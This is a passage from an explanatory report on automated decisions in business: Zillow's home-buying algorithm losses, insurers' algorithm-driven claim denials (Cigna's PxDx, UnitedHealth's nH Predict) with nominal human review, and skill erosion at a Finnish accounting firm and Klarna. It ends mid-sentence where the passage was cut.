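Barton explained on Zillow's third-quarter earnings call that the company had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later (Zillow, 2021). Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 today. Zillow expects prices to rise 6% in the four months it needs to repair and resell the house, so it predicts a sale at $424,000. Its costs will come to $30,000, so it can pay $394,000 and break even. But Zillow can lose money even if prices rise. If it pays $394,000 and prices rise by only 1%, the house sells for $404,000 and Zillow loses $20,000, about 5% of what it paid.

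The same forecast affected every offer Zillow made in a given month. A loss of $20,000 per house would total $37 million on the 1,856 homes Zillow bought in the first quarter of 2021, and $194 million on the 9,680 it bought in the third.

Sellers make the problem worse because they choose which offers to accept. According to a commentary in GeekWire, homeowners tend to refuse offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, and they know more about the house and the neighbourhood than Zillow does. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose Zillow offers $400,000 for each of ten houses that look alike in its data. Nine owners refuse and sell elsewhere for an average of $402,000. The tenth knows her house is worth only $380,000 because of a noisy neighbour, and accepts. The ten houses are worth $399,800 on average, so Zillow's offers were only $200 too high on average, but it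 loses $20,000 on the only house it buys. Testing the algorithm on past sales wouldn't reveal this, because the test would include all ten houses.

Zillow's evidence for its accuracy had a weakness, because it came mainly from houses the company didn't own. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. The same is true of the nine refusals in the example. About 90% of serious sellers turned Zillow down.

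Adverse selection also stops errors from cancelling out over time. When Zillow underestimates how fast prices will rise, its offers are too low and it makes a good profit on a few houses. When it overestimates, many owners accept and it loses money on their houses. A sudden jump in acceptances can therefore mean that the offers are too high, although a company trying to grow will probably see it as success.

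### Faster buying in 2021

| Quarter | Homes bought | Result Zillow reported or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 1,789 | 6.7% gain per home sold |
| Q1 2021 | 1,856 | 5.5% gain per home sold |
| Q2 2021 | 3,805 | 5.8% gain per home sold |
| Q3 2021 | 9,680 | $304 million write-down |
| Q4 2021 | 8,594 | 5% to 7% loss per home expected |

In early 2021 home prices were rising faster than Zillow's models predicted. Zillow Offers helped the company earn a record quarterly profit of $52 million, according to Fortune (2022), but bought fewer homes than planned. Zillow then raised its offers, and in the third quarter it bought 12 times as many homes as the 808 it had bought a year earlier, but sold only 3,032. In nine months its stock of homes grew from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion, and its borrowing under credit facilities quadrupled to $2.67 billion, according to the accounts Zillow (2021)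 filed in November.

The gains in the table are for homes Zillow sold in each quarter, many of which it had bought months earlier at lower prices. When Zillow announced the 5.8% gain in August, it was already buying the homes it would later write down. The company more than doubled its purchases twice in a row before it could know the results of the first increase.

On October 18 Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy before the pause but didn't yet own. Zillow closed the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce, which had numbered more than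 6,400 people (Michigan Public, 2021).

Zillow's forecast for the closure was also wrong, but this time it was too pessimistic. By February, the company was selling the remaining homes faster than it had expected and with better results per home (Zillow, 2022).

### Prices that analysts could not change

*What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that the complaint quotes at length, is the best-known account of events inside the company. That spring, a senior vice president reportedly told a meeting, "This is code red", because Zillow was missing its target for purchases and falling behind its rival Opendoor. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up. Analysts whose job was to confirm prices found that the company's system now added to them automatically. One addition, the "gross pricing overlay", could raise an offer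 by as much as 7%.

A former analyst told the investors' lawyers that he could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the addition, which appeared as a fixed number. Weekly emails told him not to be alarmed if his values changed. He once priced a home at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000. The system raised about one offer in ten at first, but nine in ten by September 2021. When he later reviewed homes that had failed to sell, he always concluded that they would have sold at his original price.

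Analysts complained to the machine-learning team on Slack, but the team insisted that the system was working correctly. Another former employee asked a superior whether Zillow was worried about overpaying, and the superior said the company was willing to take more risk.

The evidence that Zillow used these additions is fairly strong. Bloomberg and Business Insider published similar accounts, and Zillow has not relied on denying them in court. According to the appeals court's ruling, included in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition, Zillow argued that it didn't reveal its use of "manual overlays" until November 9 and 17, 2021. That argument makes little sense unless the overlays existed.

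The details are less certain because the employees are anonymous, some may have spoken to both reporters and lawyers, and the lawyers represent investors who want damages. Courts have let most of the case proceed and allowed the investors to sue as a group, but they haven't decided whether the allegations are true. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027.

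The witnesses also disagree about what the additions were. One said Zillow added them to its calculated prices without changing the algorithms. The analyst believed they reflected the machine-learning team's view of what homes would be worth in 60 to 90 days, but couldn't say why he believed this. If he is right, Zillow replaced its analysts' judgement partly with another forecast, so people did not simply overrule a sound algorithm.

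### What caused the losses

Barton blamed forecasting, telling investors that Zillow had been unable to predict prices accurately enough to make the business safe and that its errors had gone in both directions. This explanation is true but incomplete. A swing from a 5.8% gain to an expected loss of 5% to 7% is far outside a range of 2% either way. But Zillow's offers were too low in early 2021, and a bad model doesn't explain why the company began to overpay just as its managers were trying to buy more homes.

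House prices were still rising in the second half of 2021, but much more slowly, as Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, said on the earnings call. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data company Zonda, said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models".

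Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad were buying in the same market, but when they reported their results in November 2021, neither had anything like Zillow's problems, according to *Free exchange*, a column in The Economist. Both companies also price homes with algorithms, so automated buying alone can't explain the difference. Opendoor had grown more cautiously, operating in six markets after three years, while Zillow had reached 25 in less than two and a half. The results cover only one quarter and don't show that Opendoor's approach would be safe if house prices fell.

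Renovation delays made matters worse. Business Insider reported that holding a home cost Zillow about $225 a day. At that rate, two extra months would cost $13,500, or 3.5% of Zillow's average sale price of $387,000 in the third quarter, which is more than its 2% margin for error. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and materials, although Parker admitted that it had also overestimated how fast it could expand. A contractor in California told Business Insider that low pay was another reason, as Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting when its rival Redfin paid $2.25. Employees said Zillow had cut its renovation budgets as part of the same push to buy more homes. But Zillow attributed the write-down to the prices it had paid for homes, which the delays don't explain.

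Parker confirmed on the call that the managers had decided to buy faster after their first-quarter results. Some increase in offers was reasonable, because Zillow was making 5.5% on each home when it wanted to break even. If the market had kept rising at the same pace, it could have paid about 5.5% more. But one of the former employees recalled that the additions to offers averaged 7% to 8% by July. Even without a slowdown, increases of that size would have turned the gain into a loss of roughly 1.5% to 2.5% per home, which is close to the bottom of Zillow's own range or just below it.

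A rough calculation suggests that both the slowdown and the higher offers mattered. If Zillow was making 5.8% per home and the slowdown reduced that by about 5 percentage points, the same drop as in the median iBuyer markup, it would still have made a little under 1%. Subtracting another 7.5 points for the higher offers gives a loss of nearly 7%, within the range Zillow expected for the fourth quarter. The calculation relies on one person's recollection of the increases in offers, and the median markup includes Zillow's own sales. But the result fits the comparison with Opendoor, because the slowdown would have reduced every iBuyer's profits but caused large losses only at a company that had also raised its offers too far.

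Barton still had a good reason to close the business. He said it would have to be 10 or 20 times larger to compete, and at that size one such quarter could endanger the whole company.

### When staff see the mistake

People in the supervision experiments often failed to notice the machine's mistakes. If the accounts from inside Zillow are accurate, its analysts noticed the algorithm's mistakes and reported them but had no power to lower the offers, so more training or more careful analysts would not have helped. The analysts still priced every house, but their review became nominal when the company made the addition a number they couldn't edit.

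Zillow's managers probably didn't see this as removing a safeguard. The analysts' prices were part of the reason the company was missing its target, and they had been too low a few months earlier. A check that prevents bad purchases also prevents some good ones, and the good ones are easier to count. An internal dashboard showed executives each day how many offers owners had accepted and how many homes the company had bought, but the cost of overpaying appeared only when the homes came up for resale months later.

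The 2% range did not protect Zillow from this mistake either. Barton had announced it publicly, but it was a target for average results, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it automatically blocked purchases. In the first half of 2021, Zillow's results were above the range, which gave managers a reason to raise offers. By the time results fell below it, Zillow had bought or agreed to buy about 18,000 more homes.

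## Health insurers' automated claim reviews

Doctors who work for American health insurers can reject an automated system's recommendation, unlike Zillow's analysts, who couldn't lower an offer because the company had fixed part of the price. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the denial carries a doctor's name. Reporting on Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, suggests that the doctor's approval was often a formality.

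After patients had been treated, Cigna's PxDx compared small bills with a list, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimated how long an older patient would need nursing home care, and managers judged staff partly by how closely they kept to the estimate.

### Cigna's PxDx

Rejecting a claim on medical grounds used to cost an insurer up to a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it and a doctor then reviewed it. Paying small bills was cheaper than rejecting them. In 2010 Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings, and he removed most of the cost of rejecting a claim.

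Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", lists the illnesses for which the insurer will cover each test or treatment. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a Cigna medical director. The news organisation ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that medical directors signed these denials without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

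Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed, compared with five years of work if she had spent five minutes on each claim.

Dopke denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had cited van Terheyden's records, so spending more time on the file did not help when that doctor applied a bad rule.

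Cigna had little financial reason to look for bad rules. In 2014 it considered adding to PxDx a nerve test it had been paying for without review. It estimated that PxDx would reject more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. In another document, the company predicted that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if all those appeals succeeded, Cigna would keep about $2.3 million of the savings, less the cost of handling some 890 appeals. People seem to appeal more often when more money is at stake. Members of Cigna's Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures from a congressional committee chair that ProPublica reported later.

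Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also says that because the review happens after treatment, nobody goes without care. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna also describes its technology as a way to verify coding. This description is fair, since a matching list doesn't learn or predict anything. Medicare, the government's health insurance for older Americans, also blocks wrongly coded claims automatically.

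But Medicare's system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds, whereas Cigna told van Terheyden in a letter that his test was not medically necessary. Cigna also denies that its doctors reject claims without examining them. Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, and that requiring such reviews would mean hiring many more medical directors.

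### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. Nursing homes often have the opposite incentive, and for decades some kept patients longer than necessary. A company called naviHealth offered to manage nursing home stays for insurers, using an algorithm called nH Predict.

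A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, living situation and physical abilities. The algorithm finds similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. The case manager collects the medical records and, as the predicted date approaches, asks for more time or recommends that payment stop. A naviHealth doctor makes the final decision.

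Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described how this worked for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she still couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

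Walter's case dates from 2019, a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion. Former employees told Ross and Herman that pressure to follow the algorithm increased after the purchase. In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. Amber Lynch, a case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and paperwork deadlines. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

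naviHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and that medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. It also says the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Both accounts could be accurate, because a doctor can make every final decision while the target influences which cases reach that doctor with a request for more time.

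### What refusing costs a reviewer

A Cigna medical director who spent five minutes checking one doubtful claim could have signed 250 denials in that time at the average rate. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica doesn't report that the company punished slow doctors, but a doctor who read the files would have stood out on the scorecard.

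Case managers at naviHealth knew much more about their patients, whom they met or telephoned, but the target discouraged them from acting on that knowledge. If a case manager had 100 patients in a year, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% target would allow 17 extra days across all of them. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, described a patient for whom nH Predict had estimated 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. One such patient would use up nearly all the extra days unless others left early.

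Chance alone would also cause many misses. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. The average for 100 patients then has a standard error of 0.8 days, while the target allows an overrun of only 0.17 days. A case manager who gave every patient the right amount of care would still miss the target about four times in ten. Supervisors who looked into the reasons, as naviHealth says they did, might have excused these misses. But an employee who couldn't count on that had good reason to shorten stays.

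An insurer could reasonably want staff to follow a system that is more accurate than they are, since recruiters in the hiring experiment made a good algorithm's results worse by overruling it. But naviHealth has published no study of nH Predict's accuracy, and the length of earlier stays is a poor measure of what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted date and the patient goes home, the prediction will look correct whether or not the patient was ready. Adding such stays to the database would shorten later predictions or keep them too short.

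The division of work also separated knowledge of a case from the authority to decide it. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the decision. Yet when staff complained in 2021 that a doctor kept rejecting their requests for more care, a supervisor said the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Workloads made this worse. One case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a busy week, and said it was impossible to process them all properly.

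### Denial rates before and after automation

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives denial rates that insurers don't have to disclose. The rates are for prior authorisation, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before receiving care. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% between 2019 and 2022.

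The table shows these rates by type of facility for UnitedHealthcare and the two other largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The June 2024 figures come from a later federal review, reported in HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026).

| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 12.6% | n/a |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | 66% |
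| UnitedHealthcare, long-term hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 6.3% | n/a |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 51.3% | 54% |
| Humana, long-term hospital | 57.3% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.7% | n/a |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 48.1% | 51% |
| CVS, long-term hospital | 61.7% | 72.5% | 80% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials of nursing care rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to about 34,000 in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The timing fits the suspicion that nH Predict was responsible, but other figures count against it. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate had already tripled to 4.1% in 2020, before naviHealth took over. Humana's rate fell slightly between 2019 and 2022, although it had been a naviHealth client since 2017. CVS denied a larger share of nursing requests than UnitedHealthcare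 in every year. UnitedHealthcare also told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not determine who was admitted to a facility, which is what these rates cover, but Ross and Herman reported that it was used for admissions too.

The evidence is more direct for another UnitedHealthcare tool, which approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff. According to minutes from April 2021, reviews were faster and denials increased when the tool was tested. A company committee tentatively approved it the following month. The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, because a tool that finds relevant evidence should change some decisions. A fair test would also count how often the tool missed evidence in the patient's favour.

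All three insurers say their automation can only approve requests and that people decide the rest. But this means a reviewer can infer that the system didn't approve any of the requests they receive. At CVS, reviewers could also see the system's recommendations, although the company says it didn't direct them to look. CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals, but it approved too many requests that the company thought should be denied. An insurer can therefore affect the number of denials by adjusting how readily its system approves requests, even if the system never denies any.

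### What successful appeals show

Patients who appeal a denial of nursing care nearly always win. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the health department's inspector general, covers 19 Medicare Advantage companies. In June 2024 these companies denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute care. Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued, according to EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight MA insurer denials for long-term care, rehab services*.

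The 95% figure covers only the denials that patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, patients would appeal 180 and win 171. Nobody would have reviewed the other 820, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all of those 820 were correct, to 99%, if none were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate well below 95%. But some very sick patients, or those without family to help, may have strong cases and never appeal.

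Even the 171 denials that were reversed may not all have been mistakes, because an appeal can include medical records that the first reviewer never received. For this reason, UnitedHealthcare staff who discussed their own high reversal rate wanted to collect more information at the start.

Based on successful appeals, the main lawsuit over nH Predict claims that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, but it also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. By those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so the true error rate could be almost anything. The 0.2% figure is also doubtful, because the lawsuit may have applied a figure about other kinds of insurance to nursing home patients. PBS News Hour gave the same percentage for more than 49 million denials across the insurance industry in 2021, while all Medicare Advantage insurers denied only about 3.4 million requests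 in 2022.

A better way to measure wrongful denials is to have doctors review the files for a random sample of denials. The inspector general did this for prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. The rate for nursing homes could be higher, because the sample covered many kinds of care and the inspector general found that post-acute care was among the areas most prone to wrongful denials.

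An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without treating most patients better. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. If an insurer approved requests only from patients who would have appealed a denial, its reversals would nearly disappear, but patients who don't appeal would face the same wrongful denials as before.

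### The lawsuits in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether using either system was illegal. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. UnitedHealthcare had paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the case had no merit and that it doesn't use nH Predict for coverage decisions.

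In February 2025 a judge allowed members' breach-of-contract claim against UnitedHealth to proceed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter post critical of insurers. UnitedHealth had made promises to members about how it would decide coverage, so the doctors' actual role matters to the claim. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the algorithm to replace doctors. The court must still decide whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members. Humana faces a similar case.

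The lawsuit against Cigna, also from 2023, relies on a California rule that requires insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Maryland's insurance regulator had told ProPublica that a medical director who merely approved the software's output would find it hard to comply with that state's law.

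### New Medicare rules

A federal court ruled in 1987 that Medicare patients in nursing homes have a right to an individual assessment. Under more specific rules that took effect in January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer can refuse post-acute care in a particular type of facility only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there, so it can't send someone home just because home care costs less. These insurers must also have a committee that oversees their prior authorisation policies.

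In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that AI could help predict how long a patient would need care, but that they must decide each case on the patient's own circumstances. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected that CMS hadn't explained how to keep the prediction from influencing the decision. This omission matters because a reviewer who reads a prediction of 17 days before opening the file can consider the patient's circumstances carefully and still treat a longer stay as an exception that needs justifying. As the subcommittee describes it, the memo also doesn't address performance targets.

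The subcommittee wanted insurers to disclose how they use predictive tools, and wanted CMS to audit insurers whose denials rise sharply. CMS considered making insurers report which software and people were involved in each decision, but concluded that the benefit didn't justify the work.

The rules have had no clear effect on denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals were lower in June 2024 than in 2022, while Humana's and CVS's were higher for both. This comparison of one month with a full year is rough, and the rules had been in force for only five months when June began. A lower denial rate also wouldn't prove that insurers were following the rules, because some requests don't meet Medicare's criteria.

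The inspector general couldn't tell from the 2024 data how many denials were inappropriate and plans to review a sample of case files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, but the government is testing AI tools for it on a few services, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation.

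## Losing the ability to work without the system

Cigna's doctors knew how to judge a claim, even if their employer gave them little reason to do it carefully. Accountants at a Finnish firm, however, could no longer do one part of their job properly when the firm dropped the software that had done it almost perfectly for seven years. The Swedish payments company Klarna also decided it had relied too much on a system, an AI assistant for customer service, but it could start bringing people back straight away.

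### Software that was nearly always right

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened at the accounting firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees and does other companies' accounts. The researchers were studying automation in general and discovered the loss of skills by accident. Between November 2016 and September 2020, they held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the company that made the software and one at the national association of accounting firms. All the names they give are pseudonyms.

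The software managed fixed assets, such as machines and buildings that a company uses for years. Suppose an energy company buys a machine for €100,000. It spreads the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, but writes off 25% of the remaining value each year on its tax return. After two years it has recorded €20,000 of depreciation in its accounts and €43,750 on its tax return, and an accountant has to track the €23,750 difference. The Finnish rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

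From 2008 the accountants only had to enter the price of each item and the method of depreciation. The software did the calculations, filled in the tax form and suggested answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it when the law changed. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

The firm had taken some sensible precautions. The software could show how it had reached each figure, but the accountants rarely opened these explanations. Its maker offered training, but the firm required only one accountant, the "key user", to attend. The key user then taught the others in internal sessions. Amy and Mary were both legally responsible for many clients' records. Amy often stopped listening in the sessions because she assumed the software would take care of any change in the law, and Mary copied the software's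 suggested answers into her replies to the tax office without much thought.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the result as a loop. An accountant can make a hard task easier by getting better at it, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which works at once. Relying on the software makes the accountant less likely to build or keep the skill. Each year of correct tax forms gave the accountants less reason to follow the software's steps, keep up with the law or check the finished reports. As they did less of all three, they forgot what they had known and didn't learn what was new. Doing the task by hand would then have been harder than before, which gave them even more reason to leave it to the software.

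A second feedback loop involved the managers. The software saved time and nothing visibly went wrong, so they saw no need to make training compulsory or to test what staff knew.

In the supervision experiments, people overlooked the machine's mistakes. The accountants lost their skills even though their software made hardly any mistakes. As long as the firm kept the software, checking less did almost no harm, and nobody had occasion to notice what the accountants had forgotten.

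### Two years of missing entries

In 2015 the firm's managers replaced several accounting systems with a single one to standardize its technology. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to doing much of the work in Excel.

They had asked for features in the new system, but couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old software did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper about the same firm, quotes an accountant who remembered talk of leaving out a "luxury feature". It turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation to individual assets, and nobody allocated them for two years.

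Some months after the firm changed systems, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The key user, who might have helped, had left soon after the managers decided to drop the software. The firm had to hire consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

To recover their skills, the accountants opened old client records in the discontinued software and worked backwards from its figures to learn how it had calculated them. They studied its manual and the tax rules, and wrote manuals of their own. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but expected each team to understand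 the work without relying on its leader for answers.

The evidence for lost skill comes from people's memories, since nobody tested the accountants before or after. Only four of the people interviewed had been affected themselves. According to the 2018 paper, one of them had never managed fixed assets without the software, so it had kept her from learning the skill rather than causing her to lose it. The two papers also differ on whether the firm used the software for seven years or for more than ten.

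Some of the trouble after 2015 was extra work, which would have burdened skilled accountants too. The missing allocations are much better evidence of lost knowledge, because a skilled accountant who was short of time would still have known that the step existed.

### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna froze hiring for all jobs except engineering in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers as well as human agents did. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

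In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. Klarna started a trial in which agents would log in from home when needed, rather like Uber drivers, and planned to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app. The trial had two agents at that point, according to a Ukrainian account of the interview, Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*.

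Klarna never gave up on AI customer service, though many headlines presented this as if it had. OODAloop reported that Siemiatkowski later said the assistant was getting more work and that Klarna was hiring people for the more demanding conversations it had previously outsourced. In November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

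Klarna produced all these figures itself, and they are hard to compare. In early 2024 it counted 2.3 million conversations a month as the work of 700 agents. A year or so later, Siemiatkowski counted 1.3 million "errands" a month as the work of about 800. One errand may take several conversations, or Klarna may have changed how it estimates a human agent's output.

It is also unclear how many people lost work. According to CX Foundation (2026), Siemiatkowski says nobody at Klarna lost their job, and that the company outsourced less and didn't replace people who left. But CX Dive reported that Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the assistant. If the jobs disappeared at Klarna's outsourcing suppliers, Siemiatkowski's statement could be accurate but leave out most of the people affected.

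As of February 2026, Klarna was still planning to shrink. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expected its staff to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would have about 1,920 employees after two years, so the 2030 date suggests that it will keep hiring, but more slowly than people leave. Siemiatkowski also said he didn't expect AI to replace human customer service completely.

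### Why Klarna could change course more easily

Klarna kept its assistant and added people, while the accounting firm removed its software. Klarna had also never stopped using human agents. If the assistant took two-thirds of the chats, people presumably handled most of the rest. Klarna still outsourced work to a few thousand agents in 2025. The human agents kept practising, and Klarna could compare their results with the assistant's.

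Customer service skills are also easier to hire for. A new agent has to learn Klarna's products and rules, but many people already know how to help an annoyed customer. The accounting firm needed people who understood complicated national tax rules and could reconstruct what the software had done with each client's assets. Its own staff took about two years to learn to do this, with help from the software's maker.

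The companies also found out about their problems at different speeds. A customer who gets a useless answer can complain the same day, but the accounting firm took months to notice the missing depreciation entries, or a year by one accountant's recollection. Klarna could begin with a trial of two agents, whereas the accounting firm moved everyone to the new system and discovered the missing skills afterwards.

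If Klarna had to switch off its assistant tomorrow, it would need about 850 more agents by its own estimate, and customers would have to wait while it found them. Klarna could fix that staff shortage with money and a few months of recruiting. The accounting firm, by contrast, had enough accountants, but they didn't know what they were supposed to do.

### How well researchers can measure lost skill

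Few studies measure how much skill people lose when a system takes over their work. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that successful automation can cause people to lose knowledge of a process because they no longer take part in it. This supports Bainbridge's argument that skill fades without practice. But Vu and colleagues caution that most of this research concerns the control of complex machinery, often in emergencies, so it may not apply directly to offices.

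In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. One explanation is that they had come to depend on the AI to point out the growths.

However, this was an observational study, and the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, for example if doctors began to use the AI for those most likely to have growths. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. A randomised trial could separate these explanations by giving AI to only some of the doctors and later testing all of them without it.

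The accounting firm study has the opposite weakness, because the accountants could explain in detail how they had stopped paying attention, but nobody measured their loss of skill. Together the two studies make it likely that skilled professionals can lose ability this way, but they don't show how quickly it happens or how common it is.

### Which skills a firm can let go

Firms often have good reason to let a skill disappear. Few people need to write neatly by hand now that they type, and keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that could go into a more useful one. Penttinen accepts this in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, except where employees remain accountable for work they no longer understand.

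Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considers the old software highly beneficial and thinks the problem was simply his team's complacency. He may be right. The software saved the accountants a lot of tedious work for years, in a business with thin profit margins, and nobody has published figures showing whether this was worth more than the recovery cost.

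A firm can also pay for outside expertise instead of maintaining its own. A bakery has little reason to understand depreciation rules if it can pay an accountant who does. This argument is much weaker for an accounting firm that relies on software, because its clients are paying for that knowledge. Relying on the software also gives its maker a strong position in price negotiations, because the firm can't easily stop using it.

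Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way to calculate which roles a firm should keep. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, though their method isn't the bank's official policy. Part of it is a score for the knowledge at risk:

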